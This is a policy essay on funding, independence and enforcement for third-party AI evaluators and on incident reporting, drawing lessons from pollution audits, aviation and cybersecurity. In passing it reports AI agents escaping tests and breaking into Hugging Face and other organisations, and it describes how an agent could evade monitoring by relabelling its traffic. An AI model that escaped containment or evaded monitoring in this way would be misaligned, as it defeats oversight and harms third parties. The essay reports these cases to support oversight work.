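From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements.

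Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change the system for some factories. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
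2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

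Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of the plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect these checks. The auditors had reported airborne particles above the legal limit at only 7% of these plants, while the colleges found them above it at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where a plant would look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

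Duflo and colleagues found that, across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both old and new rules at the same time, and they reported far more violations at the plants that couldn't drop them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

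How the regulator punished violations explains this combination. It closed or threatened to close plants in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just over the limit. Only the worst polluters therefore had reason to fear an honest audit, and they were the ones that cut their pollution.

Gujarat's regulator approved similar rules for the whole scheme in 2012 and put them into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study. Moving from approval to practice took three years even though the evidence was good and the regulator was willing.

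### What carries over to AI

The four parts were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, for instance, higher pay would mostly have given auditors more money for the same invented numbers.

Central payment is the easiest to apply to AI. A fund could pay METR or Apollo a fixed fee whatever the developer thought of the report.

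Random assignment is harder with AI evaluators because they are more specialised. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all able to take the same measurements. SecureBio can't replace a team that studies deception in models, and in some areas only two or three organisations could do the work. But much of the benefit in Gujarat came from the fact that factories couldn't choose or dismiss their auditors, and that doesn't require a lottery. A public body could pick from a shortlist of qualified evaluators for each type of risk and keep them in place for two or three years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

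Rechecks can work for tests that another team can rerun on a saved copy of the model. For judgments, such as whether a company's safety culture is sound, a second team might honestly disagree with the first. If evaluators lost money over such disagreements, they would learn to predict the second team's opinion. I would therefore not tie AI evaluators' pay to accuracy for now, except where there is a clear right answer.

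The most important difference between Gujarat's auditors and AI evaluators is that the auditors could have found the truth by taking a sample and testing it in a laboratory. Their problem was dishonesty, and better incentives corrected most of it. AI evaluators are often unsure whether a model is dangerous. Paying them from a neutral fund would make them freer to admit this, but it wouldn't improve their tests.

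### What a levy would raise

Two American proposals would keep evaluators from being paid directly by the companies they examine. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient, and suggests that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, would get it started. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit evaluators, handle their funding and protect their independence.

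Contributors to a voluntary fund can stop paying, and the companies would also be running the group that set it up. A compulsory levy avoids the first problem. Listed American companies already pay one, mostly in proportion to their market value, to fund the PCAOB, which inspects their auditors. A company can't withhold its share if it dislikes an inspection.

Suppose a government set an AI levy as a percentage of revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing, which is a rate of $68 billion a year. A levy of 0.05% would raise

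$68 billion × 0.0005 = $34 million

a year from Anthropic alone. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, that would pay for 85 of them.

In practice, $34 million would probably pay for fewer specialists, because they also need computing power, offices and managers. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of up to about $850,000 per member of technical staff, although some of that goes on grants to outside researchers. At that ratio, $34 million would support about 40 specialists.

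Even so, the sum is large by the field's standards, at more than three times CAISSI's allocation and about two-fifths of the British institute's budget. METR's best-known grant, announced in 2024 and meant to last several years, was about $17 million. American charities must publish their accounts, but these can appear almost a year after the period they cover, so it is hard to say what any of them spends now. METR's team at Anthropic had six people in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

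Revenue is a better base for a levy than profit. Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter, so a levy on its profits would have raised nothing. Revenue also grows with the industry. A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, and the same levy would have raised only $2.8 million a year. An oversight body funded this way could have hired more staff as AI companies grew, without asking a legislature for more money each time. It would need a reserve for bad years, because revenue can also fall.

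A levy would still leave evaluators' income at risk, because companies would lobby for a lower rate and the officials who distribute the money could favour evaluators they find convenient. Legislators can make both harder by fixing the rate in statute, with a review every few years, and by having evaluators chosen by a board on which neither they nor the companies have a vote.

### What AEF-1 requires

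Money is only one source of influence, and AEF-1, the forum's standard, also covers ownership and staff. The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman discusses several of the standard's clauses in a critical blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), and Transluce's policy describes another.

| Clause | What it asks of the evaluator | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer had no organisational or financial control over it | Control by a rival developer |
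| 2.3 | It publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and follows it | Evaluators write their own policies |
| 2.4 | It clearly disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | A disclosed conflict is still a conflict |
| 2.4(3) | It discloses any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it | The stake can remain |
| 2.4(5) | It states whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |

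Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, shows why an evaluator's ties to a developer's rivals matter. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If it still holds the stake, clause 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose it, but clause 2.2 would not bar Goodfire from examining OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, OpenAI could reasonably object to a harsh report from a company its main competitor partly owned, and readers could reasonably question a favourable one. Under the rules American heart specialists follow when writing treatment guidelines, an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

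Bak-Coleman is most persuasive on evaluators' employment ties. The question in clause 2.4(5) covers only simultaneous employment. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist answer was still "No". Another METR evaluator worked on a report covering OpenAI shortly after leaving the company. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

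METR deserves some credit for disclosing the job talks in its own report, since the checklist question was too narrow to require it. But disclosure alone isn't enough. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

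Some of Transluce's own rules are stricter than AEF-1. It bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse. With each evaluation, it also reports whether the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees have given Transluce money. It may accept payment for evaluations if it discloses this, but it had not done any paid evaluations by November 2026. Staff must report potential conflicts of interest, which could include discussions about a job, but the policy doesn't automatically remove someone with a job offer from the project.

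### The dispute over METR and the forum

Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the whole group of organisations in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. The paper traces links among the forum's twelve members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long worried about AI. According to the paper, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. A METR board member, for instance, used to advise Transluce.

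Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. Defenders can answer that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. Bak-Coleman anticipates this and replies that the public has to be able to trust the arrangement, whatever the individuals' motives.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy sets a similar test. Staff must write down any potential conflict and ask whether, if METR published it, "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less. The question is a good one, but somebody outside the field, such as a panel of retired judges or auditors, should answer it instead of METR, because they could judge better what a reasonable outsider thinks.

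In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the pseudonymous blogger Gyges (2026) answers no, because METR isn't independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

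The social ties are real, but they haven't made METR useless. Its November report on Anthropic led to calls for new regulation, which a captured evaluator's reports usually wouldn't do. But one critical report can't show that METR has never softened another. Some of the ties are hard to avoid while evaluators and developers recruit from the same small pool, but METR could move out of the shared building fairly cheaply.

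Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". METR has far more access now, but its legal position hasn't changed.

Better funding won't fix this, because even an evaluator with a large endowment can do little if no developer gives it access. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing today's report. A developer could reduce the problem by committing to a fixed term of access, say three years, that it can end early only for a serious security breach, as judged by an outside arbitrator. A legal right of access would give stronger protection.

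Job offers are easier to deal with, and finance has rules to copy. In the United States, a regulator's senior examiner for a bank must wait a year after leaving the regulator before working for that bank. If a listed company hires its chief executive or finance chief from an accountancy firm's audit team, the firm can't audit the company for a year. AI evaluators could agree to leave an evaluation as soon as they start discussing a job with the developer, and to wait a year before joining the developer.

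A year is a long time in this field, and some good researchers would refuse to sign. Paying them during the wait would help. If 15 of the 85 specialists in the levy example left for developers each year, paying each of them a year's salary would cost $6 million, or about 18% of the levy.

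## Making companies act on what evaluators find

A developer can ignore an evaluator's warning even when the evaluator has secure funding, no ties to the developer and a desk in the developer's office. Stephen Casper and three co-authors were the first to count how often companies visibly respond, in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026.

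### What happened to 1,120 findings

Casper and his co-authors collected 449 reports on frontier AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings down:

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
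| Adverse results that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant risks without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86.0% of 179) |

The researchers took their definition of a hazard from the developers' published safety frameworks, so a company can't easily object that outsiders invented the standard. They counted a finding as having a response only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings met these conditions.

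Policymakers didn't do much better. The study found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

Some of the warnings counted in the 86% figure may have led to fixes that companies didn't announce. A company may not want to tell attackers which weakness it has just closed, or it may build the fix into its next model without crediting anyone. During METR's pilot at Anthropic, for example, METR found that the company's monitoring missed subagents, which are AI agents started by other agents. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours, Charnock and colleagues report. Outsiders know about the fix because METR wrote about it, but the study doesn't count fixes that only the evaluator documents.

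The sample may also make companies look worse than they are. Government institutes often report problems privately before a model's release, and developers probably fix more of these problems because they invited the test. Companies also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

Even so, companies would have dealt with 90% of the 179 significant findings only if they had fixed about 136 of the 154 with no documented fix. If they fixed half of the 154, 77 significant risks would remain. Nobody outside the companies can tell which is closer to the truth, but the companies could settle it by publishing a short reply to each finding.

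### From finding to correction

A finding has to go through roughly six steps before anyone can be confident that the company has corrected the problem.

| Step | What should happen | What can put force behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the board | Serious findings reach the directors as well as the team under examination | Directors' liability to shareholders |
| Deadline for a reply | The company says by a set date what it will do, or why it disagrees | The evaluator's contract, or a statute |
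| Fix | The company changes the model, its safeguards or its procedures | Lawsuits, insurance, procurement rules |
| Verification | An outsider tests whether the fix works | Insurers and buyers who won't take the company's word |
| Publication | The public sees the finding, the reply and the result of the retest | A statute, or pressure from customers and investors |
| Referral to a regulator | A public body takes over if the company doesn't fix a serious problem | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw the model |

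American drug factories already work under a similar system. After an inspection, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the managers a list of problems. If they reply within 15 business days, the agency considers their answer before deciding whether to send a warning letter. The FDA publishes its warning letters, and normally closes a case only once it has checked the corrections, often by inspecting the factory again. Meanwhile it can hold up approval of new drugs from the factory, which may worry a company more than a fine. If the problems continue, it can ask a court to stop production.

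Nothing comparable existed when METR found the flaws at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report describes no formal process for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix them. They recommend that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for its response to evaluators' findings, and that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the board. The developer would publish the recommendations it accepts, a timetable for carrying them out, its reasons for rejecting any others, and regular progress updates.

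They would eventually let evaluators take the most serious cases to a government body, but concede that this is hard to arrange while access is voluntary, because a developer may not invite in someone who can report it to the authorities. That problem largely goes away if the law requires the assessment.

Sometimes the notice has to go to more than one company, because models from different developers can share a flaw. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, say that many researchers report flaws to only one developer or to nobody. They propose a standard report form and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected company. A specialised non-profit could run this centre, because passing on reports requires trust and technical skill but no legal powers.

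Verification can easily miss a flawed fix if it only repeats the original test. METR also discovered that Anthropic's monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. An agent could relabel its traffic and avoid monitoring entirely by changing a single setting. If an engineer locked that setting but left a similar one open, the original attack would fail, but monitoring would still be easy to avoid. A developer can also train a model to pass the exact test it failed. Whoever verifies a fix should therefore try new variants of the problem.

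Evaluation results can be published without revealing every detail. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full report to the company and to the public body that supervises the verifier. Everyone else would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. Illinois will require a version of this from 1 January 2028, when developers with annual revenue above $500 million must start publishing summaries of their independent audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These summaries would be more useful if they also listed earlier findings that the company had not fixed.

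### Liability, insurance and procurement

Directors have a personal reason to read an evaluator's report. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people in the United States. Inspectors had found hygiene problems at the company's factories for years, but the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, allowed a shareholder to sue the directors over this lack of oversight. Delaware law is much more lenient towards directors who receive a warning and make a poor decision in good faith. It therefore helps more with the first step, getting findings to the board, than with getting the problems fixed.

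Lawsuits by injured people put more pressure on companies to fix the problems themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the claimants argue that its models' autonomy is no defence. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the break-in. Because ignored warnings help claimants, a company may be tempted not to look for problems, so liability works best when the law requires systems to be examined.

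Insurers can demand a fix before anyone is harmed. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many cyber insurers began to insist on multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to void the policy of an Illinois electronics manufacturer, alleging that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. Within weeks, the two sides agreed to void it.

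An AI insurer could similarly require a developer to fix serious findings within 60 days and refuse claims that arise from findings left unfixed after that. Like insurer-funded testing, this would work better for frequent, moderate losses than for catastrophes.

Government buyers can also set deadlines for fixing problems. FedRAMP, the American programme for approving cloud services, has traditionally required an independent security assessment and given suppliers 30 days to fix high-risk weaknesses and 90 days to fix moderate ones. A supplier that falls behind can lose its authorisation to serve federal agencies. Governments could buy AI on the same terms, which would need less new law than a licensing system.

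However, a developer that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers can afford to lose a government contract, and a procurement rule wouldn't cover models that the developer uses only internally. An administration could also use procurement to punish a company it dislikes, though published criteria and a right of appeal would make that harder.

### Testing the White House accord

The leaders of six companies signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

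1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes identified problems.

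The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines after its AI task force met the companies. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to have the board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so if a company hires its auditor on 31 December, the committee could meet a month later with little or nothing from the auditor to discuss.

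| Step | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| Notice to the board | Yes, through the independent committee |
| Deadline for a reply | None |
| Fix | Expected, but by no particular date |
| Verification | By the company's own team, with no duty on the auditor to retest |
| Publication | No duty to publish |
| Referral to a regulator | None |

The accord is still an improvement on what many companies had promised before. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some companies have since published fuller frameworks, but the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026)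 concludes that these still have "weak teeth". A board committee that hears directly from an outside auditor would be new for several of these companies.

The accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Consumer law adds a little indirect pressure, because the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue companies that deceive customers about their practices. A signatory that announced an auditor and never hired one would be taking a legal risk, but one that hired an auditor and then ignored the report would probably be safe, as long as it said nothing misleading about it.

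The task force could improve the accord without new legislation by asking for two more dates, one for the auditor's first report and one for the company's public reply. If a company missed either date, outsiders would at least be able to see that it had.

### What happened when chemical companies policed themselves

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which began without outside inspections or a real threat of expulsion, was a larger trial of promises without penalties. King and Lenox found that members cut pollution more slowly than non-members. They could compare the two groups because American factories must report their toxic releases to a public database every year. They followed thousands of chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each release by how toxic the substance was. They compared each plant's pollution with what they would expect for its size and line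 of business, so that big plants didn't look worse simply for being big.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. This makes sense because a company with a bad reputation gains most from a sign of good conduct, and without inspections, membership required little. King and Lenox concluded that it is hard for an industry to regulate itself without explicit sanctions.

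Their comparison had a weakness, because the companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data didn't show. In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this, using data up to 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

In a companion study, however, the same economists estimated that membership cut a plant's chance of an accident by more than two-thirds, so Responsible Care did change what companies did. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution.

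If AI companies behave similarly, the accord will work better for risks to the developer itself, such as a weakness that would let thieves copy its models, than for risks mainly to other people, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The break-in at Hugging Face falls in between, because the intrusion hit an outsider but also brought OpenAI embarrassment and the lawsuit.

Sanctions seem to affect who joins as well as how members behave. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared programmes in four industries and found that the one that explicitly threatened to expel members, in forestry, did not attract the worse polluters. Responsible Care began to require certification by outside auditors in the mid-2000s, well over a decade after it started.

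The accord has some advantages over Responsible Care. It covers six companies that journalists watch closely, so a signatory can't go unnoticed as it could among Responsible Care's more than a hundred members, and it included outside auditors from the start. Peer pressure also worked fairly well among American nuclear operators, but they had a regulator that could close a plant.

### Where a regulator can impose penalties

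Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". A framework that commits a company to little is hard to violate, so the law gives cautious legal departments a reason to keep it vague.

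The EU's powers are much stronger. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and the Act gives it a way to act at most of the six steps:

- A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, so an outside evaluator's finding has a route to the regulator.
- The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself.
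- It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.
- It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores such a request.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's recent revenue rate of $68 billion a year, 3% would be about $2 billion.

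The first cases concern the agents that broke out of tests during the summer. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It then sent both companies formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

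As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing one into each company and might open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as deliberate testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and an accidental escape doesn't obviously fit that definition.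 Stanciuc reports the opposing argument that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

Whether the exemption applies matters more than the size of any fine. If it does, the Commission can act on what evaluators find in released models but not on much of what embedded evaluators find before release. Legislators could close that gap by stating that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk begins during training and covers a company's internal use of its models.

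Formal cases also take time. In December 2023, the Commission opened its first investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The investigation was into the social network X, which the Commission fined two years later. Frontier AI changes too fast for cases that long, so the Commission will need to rely more on binding commitments and restrictions, which it can use without first imposing a fine.

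## Reporting and investigating incidents: lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

A warning that a particular safeguard has failed can reach every other developer within days, whereas the European Commission took two years to fine X. Even a yearly review of the rules is slow, because METR's time horizons grow about tenfold between reviews. Incidents can also reveal risks that nobody had listed, while reviewers tend to examine the ones they already know about.

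Learning from incidents involves collecting reports, investigating causes and imposing penalties. These jobs work best when separate organisations do them, because people say less to anyone who can punish them, and a regulator that investigates incidents in its own industry may be reluctant to blame its own rules.

| Job | American aviation | Frontier AI in California |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting reports | NASA, the space agency | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
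| Investigating causes | National Transportation Safety Board | No standing body; the developer chooses whom to let in |
| Imposing penalties | Federal Aviation Administration | Attorney general |

### Reports that the regulator can't use

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

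The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting reports of near misses in 1975, but many pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has no power over pilots, so the FAA paid it to run the system, which opened in April 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant writes down what went wrong, usually when nobody was hurt. At least two analysts read the report, normally within three working days, and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter. If the report describes a continuing hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it but can't order them to act. Reports that NASA analyses in full go into a database that anyone can search.

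People who report incidents get limited protection. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and they had no other violation in the previous five years. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

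NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in all. The reports are useful for spotting hazards, but they don't reliably show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report.

Having data does not mean that anybody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, and extremely close 85 times. The FAA held the data but had left the helicopter route open.

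Those investigators worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975. The board can demand documents and testimony. It usually asks the airline and the manufacturer to lend engineers, who know the aircraft best, but it bars the companies' lawyers and writes the conclusions alone. Nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes witnesses a little freer to talk.

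The NTSB's final reports often take more than a year, but it issues recommendations sooner when a danger is urgent. Within six weeks of the Washington collision, it recommended closing the helicopter route whenever certain runways were in use, and the transport secretary agreed the same day.

The secretary could have refused, because the board can't compel anyone. The department only has to reply to each recommendation within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board has made more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and judges that about four in five have led to acceptable action. Some of the rest were important. In 1970 the board first urged railways to install equipment that stops a train automatically. Congress required it in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in December 2020.

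### Warnings with a deadline

Aircraft designs last for decades, so a thorough report is still useful after a year. Software changes every few weeks, which makes computer security a closer match for AI.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and overloaded them. It infected perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. A friend of Morris's anonymously posted instructions for stopping it, but the network was so disrupted that the message arrived too late to help. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the CERT Coordination Center, a permanent office that anyone could contact about a security problem and whose staff would know whom to warn.

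CERT helped establish coordinated disclosure. Under this practice, someone who finds a flaw in software tells its maker privately, often through CERT, and the maker has a fixed time to repair it before the details become public. CERT normally allows 45 days and then publishes the details whether or not a repair exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, allows 90 days. As of July 2019, makers had met that deadline for about 96% of the flaws it had reported.

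The threat of publication seems to speed up repairs. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated that disclosure made a software vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. AI developers may need longer than 45 days if they have to retrain a model, but they can restrict access in the meantime, so a deadline for some protective step is still realistic.

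Warnings also need a common vocabulary. Until 1999, security companies gave the same flaw different names, so a customer using two security products couldn't easily tell whether both had found the same flaw. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, then started the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each publicly known flaw a single number. The first list had 321 entries, and about 40,000 were added in 2024 alone. MITRE could manage that growth only because more than 400 companies and other organisations assign numbers in their own areas under shared rules.

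On 15 April 2025, a letter leaked in which a MITRE vice-president told the board of CVE, the catalogue of software vulnerabilities, that MITRE's government contract to run it would expire the next day. Security teams worldwide use CVE numbers to track repairs, and no replacement was ready. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency extended the contract at the last moment, for eleven months.

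The scare prompted some back-ups. Members of the catalogue's board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, which hoped to run the catalogue with money from several sources. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre launched a decentralised numbering scheme, and in May the EU opened a vulnerability database it had already been preparing. In September the American agency argued that the catalogue should remain public and free, and said it would consider more varied funding. Having several catalogues is safer than relying on one, but it could bring back the confusion over names that CVE was meant to end. A register of AI incidents would do better to start with more than one funder, or with a share of the levy on developers.

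Cybersecurity has been weaker at investigating causes. In 2022 the US government created a Cyber Safety Review Board, partly modelled on the NTSB, but gave it part-time members and no power to demand evidence. The board still published a highly critical report on how Chinese hackers had read American officials' email through Microsoft's systems. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members during their inquiry into intrusions at telephone companies.

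### What AI developers have to report

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The law requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

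The law recognises four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm. One of these three is loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises it. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The kind that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

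The report can be very short. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers don't have to volunteer other information an investigator would want, such as what tools the model had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and which employees had seen warning signs.

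Large developers must also send the office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

Europe's reporting duty is broader. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice sets deadlines. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the problem. Because the code includes cyberattacks that injure nobody, it comes much closer to covering the Hugging Face break-in,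 provided the Act applies to models that escape from a test.

Voluntary databases partly fill the gaps. The AI Incident Database has collected cases since 2020, mostly from the press. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, monitors news automatically. Both depend on information that is already public. For example, the AI-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) names only GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI later found that an unreleased research model had done most of the damage.

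Transluce studies the traces that AI agents leave on public websites to find incidents that no company has announced. Its *Incident Investigations* page lists five cases. In one, agents running on several companies' models tried to get past website restrictions during benchmark tests, apparently without success. In another, something was searching historical newspapers in a way that suggested a new task for AI agents, but the investigators couldn't identify the model or its operator. AI agents carry no equivalent of an aircraft's registration number, and Transluce, unlike crash investigators, cannot demand the operator's records.

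### The Hugging Face break-in

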